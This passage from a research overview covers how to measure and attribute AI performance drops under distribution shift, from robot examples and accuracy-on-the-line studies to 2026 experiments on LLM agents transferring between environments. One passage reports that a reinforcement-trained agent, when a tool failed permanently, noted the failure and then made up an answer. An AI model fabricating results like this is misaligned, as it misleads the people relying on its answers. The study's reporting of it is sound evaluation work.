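If only the maximum had changed, the robot would still have reached 84% of it and scored 0.84 × 0.70 = 0.59 at the new site. The lower maximum therefore accounts for 0.21 of the drop, and the robot's larger shortfall accounts for the other 0.10.

We can also reverse the order of the two steps. If the robot fell to 70% of the maximum while still at the old site, it would score 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, a loss of 0.135. Lowering the maximum would then reduce the score by another 0.175.

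The two answers differ because the causes overlap. Out of 1,000 parcels, there are 250 that a robot could have sorted at the old site but no robot can sort at the new one. If the robot's extra failures are spread evenly, its larger shortfall would have made it fail on about 36 of these 250 anyway. Either cause alone would have made the robot fail on those 36, so we attribute them to whichever cause we consider first.

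| Rule | Due to the lower maximum | Due to the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the maximum first | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Lower the robot's share first | 0.175 | 0.135 |
| Average the two orders | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Compare regrets (0.15 and 0.21) | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The last rule assumes that an equally well-prepared robot would score 0.15 below the maximum at every site. Under this assumption, the order of the steps makes no difference. But the assumption fails when the maximum is low, because at a site with a maximum of 0.10, the robot would have to score below zero.

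The first row is usually the most useful for a decision about the new site. It compares the robot's score there with that of a robot prepared as well for the new site as ours was for the old one. Better training could raise the score by more than 0.10, because the maximum is 0.21 above the current score.

### Comparing at equal difficulty

The maximum tells us what the best policy could do, but a site can also become harder for ordinary robots while its maximum stays the same. If we have estimated difficulties from item response theory, we can calculate how well a robot of a given ability should do at each site. Suppose robots used to both sites give difficulties of −0.4 for the old site and 0.5 for the new one, and our robot has an ability of 1.0. Its expected scores are

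$$\sigma(1.0+0.4)=0.80,\qquad \sigma(1.0-0.5)=0.62$$

The robot scores 0.49 at the new site, the score we would expect from an ability of 0.46, since σ(0.46 − 0.5) = 0.49. So it performs as if it had lost 0.54 units of ability. Of the 0.31 drop in score, greater difficulty explains 0.18 and the apparent loss of ability explains the other 0.13.

On the ability scale, this division doesn't depend on the order. The gap between ability and difficulty shrinks by 1.44 units, of which the site accounts for 0.90 and the robot for 0.54. The order does matter when we convert to points, because the curve is steeper in the middle than near its ends. If we lower the robot's ability first, its part is 0.10 instead of 0.13.

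The method needs robots accustomed to each site, and some robots or parcels common to both. If every robot came from the old site, the method would count their shared trouble with polished floors as task difficulty, and our robot would seem to have lost little or no performance.

Even with suitable robots, the formula doesn't account for the maximum possible score at each site. It predicts that a robot with an ability of 3 would score 92% at the new site, where no policy can exceed 70%. Multiplying by the maximum score $J^*$ fixes this, giving $J=J^*\sigma(\theta-\beta)$, but then we have to re-estimate the abilities and difficulties.

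Using a single difficulty for a whole site can also mislead. If half of the new site's parcels have a difficulty of −1 and half have 2, the average is still 0.5, but a robot with an ability of 1.0 would be expected to score 0.57 rather than the 0.62 predicted from the average. About a third of the robot's apparent loss would come from the averaging. It is safer to predict the score for each parcel separately, or to compare only parcels of equal difficulty.

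### A baseline from other models

Often nobody knows the maximum scores or has agents familiar with both domains. Researchers in image classification need neither, because they use the scores of many other models on the same two tests as a baseline.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of why a baseline is necessary. One model falls from 0.80 to 0.75 between the old and new tests, and another falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second has the larger drop and the higher new score, so neither number settles which model copes better with the change. They therefore plotted old scores against new scores for 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The points lay close to a straight line when they put both scores on a log-odds scale:

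$$\operatorname{logit}\,\ell(x)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the new score that the line predicts for a model with old score $x$. A model's effective robustness is its actual new score minus this prediction:

$$\rho=J_{\text{new}}-\ell(J_{\text{old}})$$

For an invented line with $w=1$ and $b=-0.7$, the predictions for the two models are 0.67 and 0.82. The first model's effective robustness is 0.08 and the second's is −0.06.

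A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. In one test, models had to classify the worst frame from a short stretch of video. Models trained to withstand deliberately altered images averaged 6.7 points above the line. But among models with one common design, this training lowered the score on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average. They were above the line only because their scores on ordinary frames had fallen even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in the new score that a training method produces.

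Of the methods tested on 204 models, only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three models trained this way were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. A fourth was 0.23 points below it, although it was trained on the same 300 million images as one of the three.

The line doesn't show why a typical model's score falls. Suppose robots that score 0.80 at the old site usually score 0.52 at the new one. Our robot's effective robustness is then −0.03, so its decline is fairly normal for robots with this training. The new site may be harder, or all of these robots may be unprepared for it. In the ImageNet study, people had checked the labels, and in a separate experiment people did about equally well on the original test and on a new version of it. The models' lower scores on the new version are therefore unlikely to come from a lower maximum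 possible score.

### Where the line held

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, in several domains and found that the line was common. The last column below shows how much of the variation in new scores the line accounted for.

| Old test | New test | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A fresh collection of similar photographs | 0.997 |
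| ImageNet | A fresh collection of similar photographs | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects in other light and textures | 0.975 |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.881 (pretrained models), 0.536 (others) |

The bounds from domain-adaptation theory allow a wide range of new scores for any old score, so they don't imply such regularity. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the old domain moved it along the line relating old scores to new ones, but rarely off it.

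Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. In the new domain, the centres move closer together by a factor $\alpha$, shift a little in a random direction, and the clouds widen by a factor $\gamma$. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

$$\Phi^{-1}(J_{\text{new}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(J_{\text{old}})$$

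where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, an old score of 95% becomes 88% and an old score of 80% becomes 72%. The random shift hardly matters when the data have many features, because it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses. This requires the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. If the change affects exactly the features they rely on, the argument fails.

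### Where it broke

Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs weakened the linear fit, giving an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as the model of the two clouds suggests.

The line failed more seriously on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a falling line within this scatter. They took ten copies of a network with different random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, longer training slightly raised the score on familiar hospitals and lowered the score at the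 new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten copies together and kept only the longest training runs. They also found falling lines, to different extents, in four of five other datasets. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best score in the familiar domain will miss the one that does best in the new domain.

Wrong labels are one cause of a falling line, where models that score higher on familiar data score lower on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the right answer. The line rose when the labels were clean. It fell when they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they had memorised every error. For models that had not completely fitted the training data, the line still rose, but less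 clearly. In a simpler simulated problem, adding data with noisy labels improved the score on familiar data and worsened the score on unfamiliar data.

There is also the question of which test counts as the old one. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from another collection, YFCC. With ImageNet as the old test, the YFCC models looked more robust, but with a YFCC test the ImageNet models did. A model tends to score worse on an "old" test that doesn't match its training, which lowers the prediction and makes its new score look impressive. Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane that predicts the new score from both old tests:

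$$\operatorname{logit}\,\ell(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b$$

In a similar comparison on one CIFAR-like test, the apparent advantage of ImageNet models shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. The correction requires a test that matches each model's training data. Outsiders usually can't build one for a modern language model because they don't know what data the developers used.

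The line also requires correct answers from the new domain, at least for the models used to fit it. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that the rate at which two networks agree with each other often follows a line too, and measuring agreement requires no correct answers. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting new scores, found that current methods fail when the groups in the data differ in a strong misleading clue. This failure did not occur when the groups were just different kinds of object.

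### Does a benchmark on the line test robustness?

This kind of misleading clue is called a spurious correlation. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most pictures of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, so a model may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow.

Suppose a new test puts the cows on sand. The models that relied most on the background gained the most from it on the old test and lose the most on the new one, so scores on the two tests should not rise together. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that if the scores lie close to a rising line, the new test hasn't changed any clue in a way that hurts the models, so it can't show which models rely on such clues. Most leading benchmarks have such a line. In a later version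 of the paper, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the clues.

In some benchmarks, the average may hide such harmful changes. Here are invented scores for three parcel robots. At the old site, fragile parcels nearly always had red tape, but at the new site the tape is misleading on a fifth of parcels.

| | Old site | New site, normal tape | New site, misleading tape | New site overall |
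| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Robot B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Robot C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The overall scores rise in a straight line with the old scores, even though the robots with better old scores do worse on the misleading parcels. Robot C is still the right choice for a manager who cares only about the total, but a hospital can't accept worse results for one group of patients because its total is better.

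In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in real benchmarks. They recorded which models classified which images correctly, then searched by computer for the subset of a given size on which old and new scores were most negatively correlated. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total. Patients with certain conditions of the lung lining were somewhat more common in the subset (68%, against 61% overall). In PACS, a benchmark of objects in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

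A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on models they hadn't used in the search. They also found that random subsets still had a positive correlation and that the most frequently misclassified images had only a weak correlation, so the search wasn't merely picking out hard images. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the large subsets, but they don't identify the clue behind each one. The method also needs many models. For the tissue images, it took about 610 before adding another changed the overall correlation by less than 1%.

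We can still use a benchmark on the line to measure how much performance a typical model loses, but not to reliably rank methods for avoiding misleading clues. Even among benchmarks designed to rank these methods, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one often did poorly on another. They advise choosing the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. Almost all of this evidence concerns classifiers, mostly of images. An agent that acts over many steps can also lose performance because its actions have new consequences, and we can't estimate the size of that loss from a line fitted to image tests.

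### Following the recovery

An agent that keeps learning may regain some of its lost performance, which a single score can't show. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota, beat the best human players under fixed conditions. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) recounts that when the public could play against it, people found simple tricks that defeated it. The program did not adapt to these tricks, as human players easily do.

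Research on open-world novelty studies how agents cope with changes their designers did not tell them about. Doctor and colleagues describe the US defence programme SAIL-ON, in which some teams introduced new objects, rules, goals or events into an environment and other teams built agents to detect, characterise and accommodate them. Such test environments include versions of Angry Birds, Monopoly and Cartpole.

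Three numbers describe what happens to such an agent after a change: the immediate drop, the time to recover and the final level. Compare two parcel robots that both scored 0.80 at the old site. The first scores 0.49 at the new site and stays there. The second starts at 0.35, rises steadily to 0.65 over 20 days and stays there. The second robot's immediate drop is larger, 0.45 against 0.31, but its score overtakes the first's on the tenth day. It needs about 19 days to match the first in total parcels sorted, so the first robot is better for a two-week job and the second for a permanent one.

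The time to recover depends on what counts as recovery. If it means returning to 0.80, neither robot can recover, because the maximum is 0.70. If it means reaching 84% of the new maximum, as at the old site, the target is 0.59, and the second robot reaches it after 16 days.

Testers also need to keep a copy of the agent in the old environment for comparison, since an agent that was still improving before the change may gain points for reasons unrelated to adapting. If they reset the agent's memory after each attempt, as many benchmarks do, they measure only the immediate drop.

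### Reporting a decline

If the parcel robot's scores come from 500 parcels at each site, the 95% interval for the raw drop of 0.31 is roughly 0.25 to 0.37. With 50 parcels at each site, it would be roughly 0.13 to 0.49. Both intervals assume that the parcels are independent, so ten attempts at one parcel don't count as ten parcels.

More parcels don't reduce uncertainty about the maximum. Suppose the engineers know only that the new site's maximum lies between 0.70, the score of the best robot so far, and 0.80, the share of parcels that arrive before their lorry leaves. If the maximum is 0.70, the robot's part of the drop is 0.10. If it is 0.80, the robot's part is 0.18, because a robot that still reached 84% of the maximum would have scored 0.67.

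A useful report of this decline would contain the following:

| What to state | For the parcel robot |
| --- | --- |
| Both scores, with the number of parcels | 0.80 and 0.49, on 500 parcels each |
| Raw drop | 0.31 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.37) |
| Both maxima, and where they come from | 0.95; between 0.70 (best robot so far) and 0.80 (parcels that arrive in time) |
| Robot's part of the drop, and the rule used | 0.10 to 0.18, lowering the maximum first |
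| Expected score at matched difficulty | 0.62, or 0.52 to 0.71 if the new site's difficulty is uncertain by 0.4 either way |
| Agents behind the difficulty estimates | Robots used to both sites |
| Number of separately trained copies | One |
| Learning during the test | None |

The interval for the raw drop doesn't account for the fact that only one trained copy was tested. On the tissue images, networks of the same design with similar old scores got very different new scores depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. If the manager plans to buy robots of this type that are each trained from scratch, she needs results from several of them.

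## How well do agents trained in one domain perform in another?

Video games provided the first large experiments on how agents trained in some settings perform in new ones. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI presented CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a program, so they could train agents on any number of levels and test them on new ones. With fewer than about 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on new levels than on old ones, and some gap remained even with 16,000. Their follow-up, Procgen, extended the test to 16 games. Agents typically needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they could handle new ones, and in some games as many as 10,000 to close the gap. The old and new levels come from the same program, so the new ones are no harder on average and the gap reflects the agents' lack of preparation.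 (An agent can also handle new CoinRun levels well and pursue the wrong goal in them, which is a separate problem.)

Language models start with far more knowledge than these game players did, and developers then train them further on multi-step tasks. Three studies from 2026 tested how well this further training carries over to new tasks. A fourth used a small puzzle solver, which allowed tighter control over what was new.

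### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used five text environments:

- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- SearchQA, questions to answer with a search engine
- TextCraft, a game about crafting items
- ALFWorld, a household with rooms and objects
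- BabyAI, a grid world with simple commands

They split each environment's tasks into an easy and a hard group by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in eight attempts before training, and trained separate agents on each group. The table shows the larger model's percentage scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
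| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced between 64% and 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. This suggests that the untrained model failed many hard tasks because it didn't know the environment, which easy tasks are enough to teach. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks reduced the smaller model's turns per task from 11 to about 4, which also fits this explanation. SearchQA is different, because even training on hard questions left the larger model at 27%.

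The experiment labels tasks "easy" or "hard" by how often the model failed them, so it shows only that training on tasks the model could often do helps with tasks it usually couldn't, whatever made them hard.

Hard tasks were the better training material for the larger model, which got a higher overall score from them in four of the five environments. For the smaller model this was true in only two. One likely reason is the training method, GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between them. With eight attempts and rewards $R_1,\dots,R_8$, attempt $i$ gets the weight

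$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the task. The smaller model initially solved 2.3% of the hard TextCraft tasks. If every task had this success rate, all eight attempts would fail on $0.977^8$, or 83%, of the tasks. For the larger model, which solved 16%, they would all fail on 25%. Consistent with this, the smaller model learned more from easy TextCraft tasks (76.9% overall, against 72.3% from hard ones), and the larger model learned more from hard tasks (81.3%, against 76.4% from easy ones). Tasks on which every attempt fails can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model solved only 8% of the hard ALFWorld tasks and still learned more from them than from the easy ones.

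Training on easy tasks before hard ones usually gave the best results, as we would expect if an agent needs some early successes before it can learn anything from hard tasks.

### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment and tested them in the other four. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points. The columns headed "others" show the average change over those four environments.

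| Trained in | 3 billion: same | 3 billion: others | 7 billion: same | 7 billion: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

After training, scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment, but the average gain in new environments was less than a tenth of the gain in the training environment. Most of the benefit of training did carry over from easy to hard tasks within the same environment.

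The bigger model's largest gain outside its training environment was on WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised its score by 18.5 points. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. After practising with a search engine, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. Both environments reward good search queries, although they look different.

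The largest loss was in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues found that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and that the agent had come to depend on the list. However, the 3-billion-parameter model had the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4%, so the list alone can't explain the loss.

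Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its performance there could hardly get worse. They therefore gave it some training first. One version was briefly trained with reinforcement learning in WebShop. Another learned from expert demonstrations in SciWorld and from its own recorded attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld.

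The second version then trained for 150 steps in one environment, and the table shows the results. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for the gains in that environment.

| Trained in | Gain at home (points) | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
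| SciWorld | 20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

All twelve scores in other environments fell after training, so SciWorld "transferred best" only in that training on it lowered scores the least. Surface similarity between environments predicted the losses poorly. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet training on ALFWorld hurt performance in SciWorld more than training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, did.

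### Why some training domains do less damage

The agent that gained the most in its training domain also lost the most in other domains. To test whether larger gains cause larger losses, Liu and colleagues doubled the training in Sokoban to 300 steps. This raised the gain in Sokoban from 36 to 68 points, more than the agent trained in ALFWorld had gained there, but the average loss in the other domains grew only from 3.7 to 4.7 points. Success fell from 20.0% to 17.5% in ALFWorld and from 13.0% to 9.7% in SciWorld, and rose from 34.0% to 36.9% in WebShop.

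Liu and colleagues conclude that the domain matters as well as how much the agent learns. The results only partly support this. In WebShop, the longer-trained Sokoban agent beat the ALFWorld agent 36.9% to 30.5%, but in SciWorld the two were about equal (9.7% and 10.0%).

They argue that training in a domain preserves other skills better if each observation contains a lot of information and the tasks require long plans. They measured the amount of information by the length of the text describing each state, and the length of plans by the average number of steps per attempt.

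| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both measures, while WebShop and ALFWorld are each low on one. With only four environments, many other pairs of properties would fit equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The second measure is also flawed because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. The starting model failed at about 86% of Sokoban puzzles, so failures alone account for about 43 of Sokoban's average of 44 steps. The measure therefore mostly reflects the model's failure rate, which could be high for reasons unrelated to planning.

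The evidence for the first part is better, because Liu and colleagues changed the amount of text and kept the tasks the same. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the state, such as the colour of a wall. Average success in the other environments rose by 1 to 5 points in all six comparisons, and performance in the training environment barely changed. Still, eight of the nine scores for the second version stayed below their starting values. One suggested addition to ALFWorld is a monitor that displays a WebShop page, and an agent trained with such text has already seen something of WebShop.

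Turning off step-by-step reasoning usually made transfer worse. Scores in untrained environments were lower in 13 of 17 comparisons, and the ALFWorld agent's success in WebShop fell from 30.5% to 1.0%. In the environments they were trained in, agents sometimes did better without reasoning. In Sokoban, for example, the gain from training rose from 36 to 61 points. In such cases, testing only in the training environment would have favoured turning reasoning off, even though this usually made transfer worse.

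### Did training add skills or erase them?

Both studies trained agents in WebShop and ALFWorld, but their results sometimes differ in direction. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' larger model scored 5.7 points higher in WebShop, while Liu and colleagues' second version scored 7.8 points lower. The studies used different model families and settings, and Xi and colleagues' WebShop scores include partial credit.

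The starting points also differed. Liu and colleagues' models had recently practised in some of the test environments, so they could lose newly learned skills. Their first version had learned WebShop in just 20 training steps, and its success rate there fell from 34% to 15% after training in either Sokoban or ALFWorld. However, its success rate in ALFWorld also fell, from 26% to 11%, after further WebShop training, even though it hadn't previously practised in ALFWorld.

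Practice from demonstrations and recorded attempts helped agents retain their performance in the environments it covered. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell by 11% of its starting value with this practice and by 56% without it. But it hurt performance in Sokoban, which it didn't cover. After WebShop training, Sokoban success fell by 36% with the practice and rose by 2% without it.

Well-established skills seem to be more durable. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion model fully in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. It lost about 2 points on average in the first environment, and never more than 9.3. A developer who knows the new domain can therefore often just train the agent there too. The order of training can still affect performance in a third domain. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft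 than agents that trained in the reverse order.

### The same tasks with different words and tools

A new environment changes many things at once. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the environment the same and changed one element at a time. They trained two agents from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about places, using 12 tools that look up names, coordinates, telephone numbers and prices. One agent learned by imitating correct solutions (supervised training) and the other by reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

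| Change in the test | Supervised | Reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Vague or colloquial requests | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Requests padded with irrelevant details | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Different keyword for a tool's inputs | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Synonym as the name of the coordinate tool | 75.5 | 91.7 |
| Synonym as the name of the adult-price tool | 78.5 | 87.7 |

The reinforcement-trained agent performed well when the tools changed, but its score fell 30 points when the requests contained irrelevant details. Some vague requests may have become impossible to answer, since the rewriting could leave out a place's name. But the supervised agent still answered 78.3% of the vague requests, so at least that many were answerable. The reinforcement-trained agent answered 74.8%, so at least some of its failures reflect a lack of preparation.

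When Lv and colleagues renamed the tool "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name", the supervised agent's accuracy fell from 82% to 67%. Renaming a tool doesn't make a task harder for an agent that reads the tool's description, but this agent had apparently learned to associate the task with the old name.

Other changes contradicted what the agents had learned. In one test, Lv and colleagues kept a familiar tool name but wrote in the tool's description that the agent must no longer use it for the old purpose. In another, a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named its replacement. A third test reversed the order in which the agent had to look things up. In the fourth, a necessary tool failed permanently, and the correct response was to decline to answer.

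They also tried a remedy for supervised training, changing about 30% of the examples to include renamed tools, unexpected replies followed by a correct recovery, and fatal errors followed by a refusal.

| Test | Model before training | Supervised agent | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar name, forbidden use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Tool names its replacement | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
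| Reversed order of look-ups | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Share of fatal errors it recognised and declined | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The first three rows give the change in accuracy relative to the unmodified test. These changes appear to be percentages of the original score, because the supervised agent lost 67.7 in the first row after 200 training steps, more than its entire original score of about 66%. If so, training made the model lose a larger share of its score when the test was modified, but it still scored higher than the untrained model. With a forbidden tool, the supervised agent would score about 41% and the untrained model about 21%.

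The reinforcement-trained agent was better than the supervised agent at handling misleading names and tools that named a replacement, but not at handling the reversed order. It also did better when Lv and colleagues changed the task from looking up places to registering patients but kept the same underlying steps. Neither agent reliably declined to answer when a tool failed permanently. The supervised agent ignored the error message and gave an answer. The reinforcement-trained agent often noted that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Every question in its training had an answer, and its reward was based 80% on accuracy and 20% on format, so declining had never improved its reward.

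The remedy removed most of the losses, but each kind of changed example mainly helped with its own kind of change. Using only examples with refusals raised the refusal rate to 99.2% but left a loss of 38.9 in the first test. Lv and colleagues generated the changes without using the specific variations in the test, but the remedy still prepares an agent for kinds of change that its designers anticipated. Its success with those is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle other kinds.

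### Which gaps in training matter

In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (2026), Gangloff and Hůla controlled exactly what was new. They trained a puzzle solver with about 1.1 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the language models above, on six-by-six Sudoku-like grids. In every puzzle, each row and column must contain each number once, and two to four extra rules apply. These come from a pool of 49, with rules such as "each number in row 6 is the number above it in row 1 plus 3, starting again from 1 after 6".

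One version of the solver received a short symbolic description of the extra rules, another received two solved puzzles with the same rules, and a third received neither. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each version solved completely.

| What is new in the test | No information | Description | Solved examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
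| A pair of rules that never occurred together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had all occurred together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The kind of gap in training matters more here than the number of withheld rules. In the third row, training included every rule in the test but never combined certain pairs of them in one puzzle. The score for the version with descriptions still fell from 98.5% to 67.6%. The score without rule information barely changed, which suggests that the puzzles were not much harder.

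Gangloff and Hůla then kept the test puzzles fixed and changed only the training. When none of the 500 sets of rules in training combined the two separated groups, the version with descriptions solved 67.6% of the puzzles. With 25 such sets it solved 89.2%, and with 100 it solved 96.6%, so most of the improvement came from the first 25. Since the test puzzles stayed the same, their difficulty can't explain the improvement.

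In the last row, the solver did worse with an accurate description of the rules than with no description. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a solver that always gets a description never learns to work out the rules from the grid, so they blanked out the description in half of the training puzzles. This raised the score from 34.6% to 58.8%, above the 52.1% of the version with no information, but lowered the score on new combinations of familiar rules by about 2 points.

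The choice of which puzzles to withhold can also change the conclusion. An earlier version of the study reported 66% for descriptions on new combinations, while the current version reports 98.5%. Gangloff and Hůla ran the old and new training code on both divisions of the puzzles and got the low score with the old division, whichever code they used.

### Do harder domains make better training?

Three of the studies improved transfer by making training less predictable, with irrelevant text, altered tools or missing descriptions. The CoinRun and Procgen agents also needed variety, which came from more levels. An agent that always gets the same tool names or an accurate description can succeed by relying on them, but it does badly when they change or are no longer useful.

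The studies give less clear support for training on hard tasks. Within an environment, hard tasks gave the better overall score in only 6 of Xi and colleagues' 10 comparisons. Across environments, Liu and colleagues' ranking seems to favour harder domains, since the starting model failed most often in Sokoban and SciWorld. Xi and colleagues' results don't confirm this. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the easiest environment, BabyAI, transferred worst, but among the other four, average transfer fell steadily as difficulty rose from TextCraft to ALFWorld. For their 3-billion-parameter model, TextCraft and ALFWorld were the two hardest environments, yet one transferred worst and the other second best.

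A developer who doesn't know which domains an agent will work in therefore has more reason to choose varied training tasks than hard ones. The tasks also need to be easy enough for the agent to succeed sometimes.

### From small models to larger ones

Researchers can use small models in simulated settings to run experiments that outsiders can't run on a commercial model. They can choose the training data, keep the test fixed and train the same model several times. Such experiments can show that a particular gap in training causes a particular failure, but they are much less useful for estimating how large the drop in performance would be in a bigger model.

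Xi and colleagues' two models come from the same family and had the same training, but TextCraft was the worst training environment for the 3-billion-parameter model and the best for the 7-billion-parameter one. BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score by 13 points and lowered the larger one's by 18. Because the results differ so much between these two sizes, we can't assume that they hold for much larger models.

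In these studies, "untrained" means only that a domain was left out of the last stage of training, so the experiments measure transfer from that stage alone. Earlier training data for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 may have included text about WebShop and ALFWorld, which were public years before either model appeared.

These experiments may differ most from commercial practice in the number of training domains. Liu and colleagues trained each agent further in only one environment. Xi and colleagues trained some agents in all five, which left no new environment to test them in. The puzzle solver handled new combinations almost perfectly after training on 500 sets of rules, and game-playing agents coped with new levels after training on enough other levels. In both cases, though, the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. None of these experiments shows how many domains an agent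 has to train in before it does well in a new one.

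## How do the strongest models perform on unfamiliar tasks?

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly which tasks are new to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because the developers don't publish the training data. Gangloff and Hůla, by contrast, knew exactly which rules were new to their puzzle solver. Testers can build novelty into a test by altering known problems or inventing new ones. Otherwise they have to infer it, as Krsteski and Meyer tried to do from tasks that proved easier than predicted.

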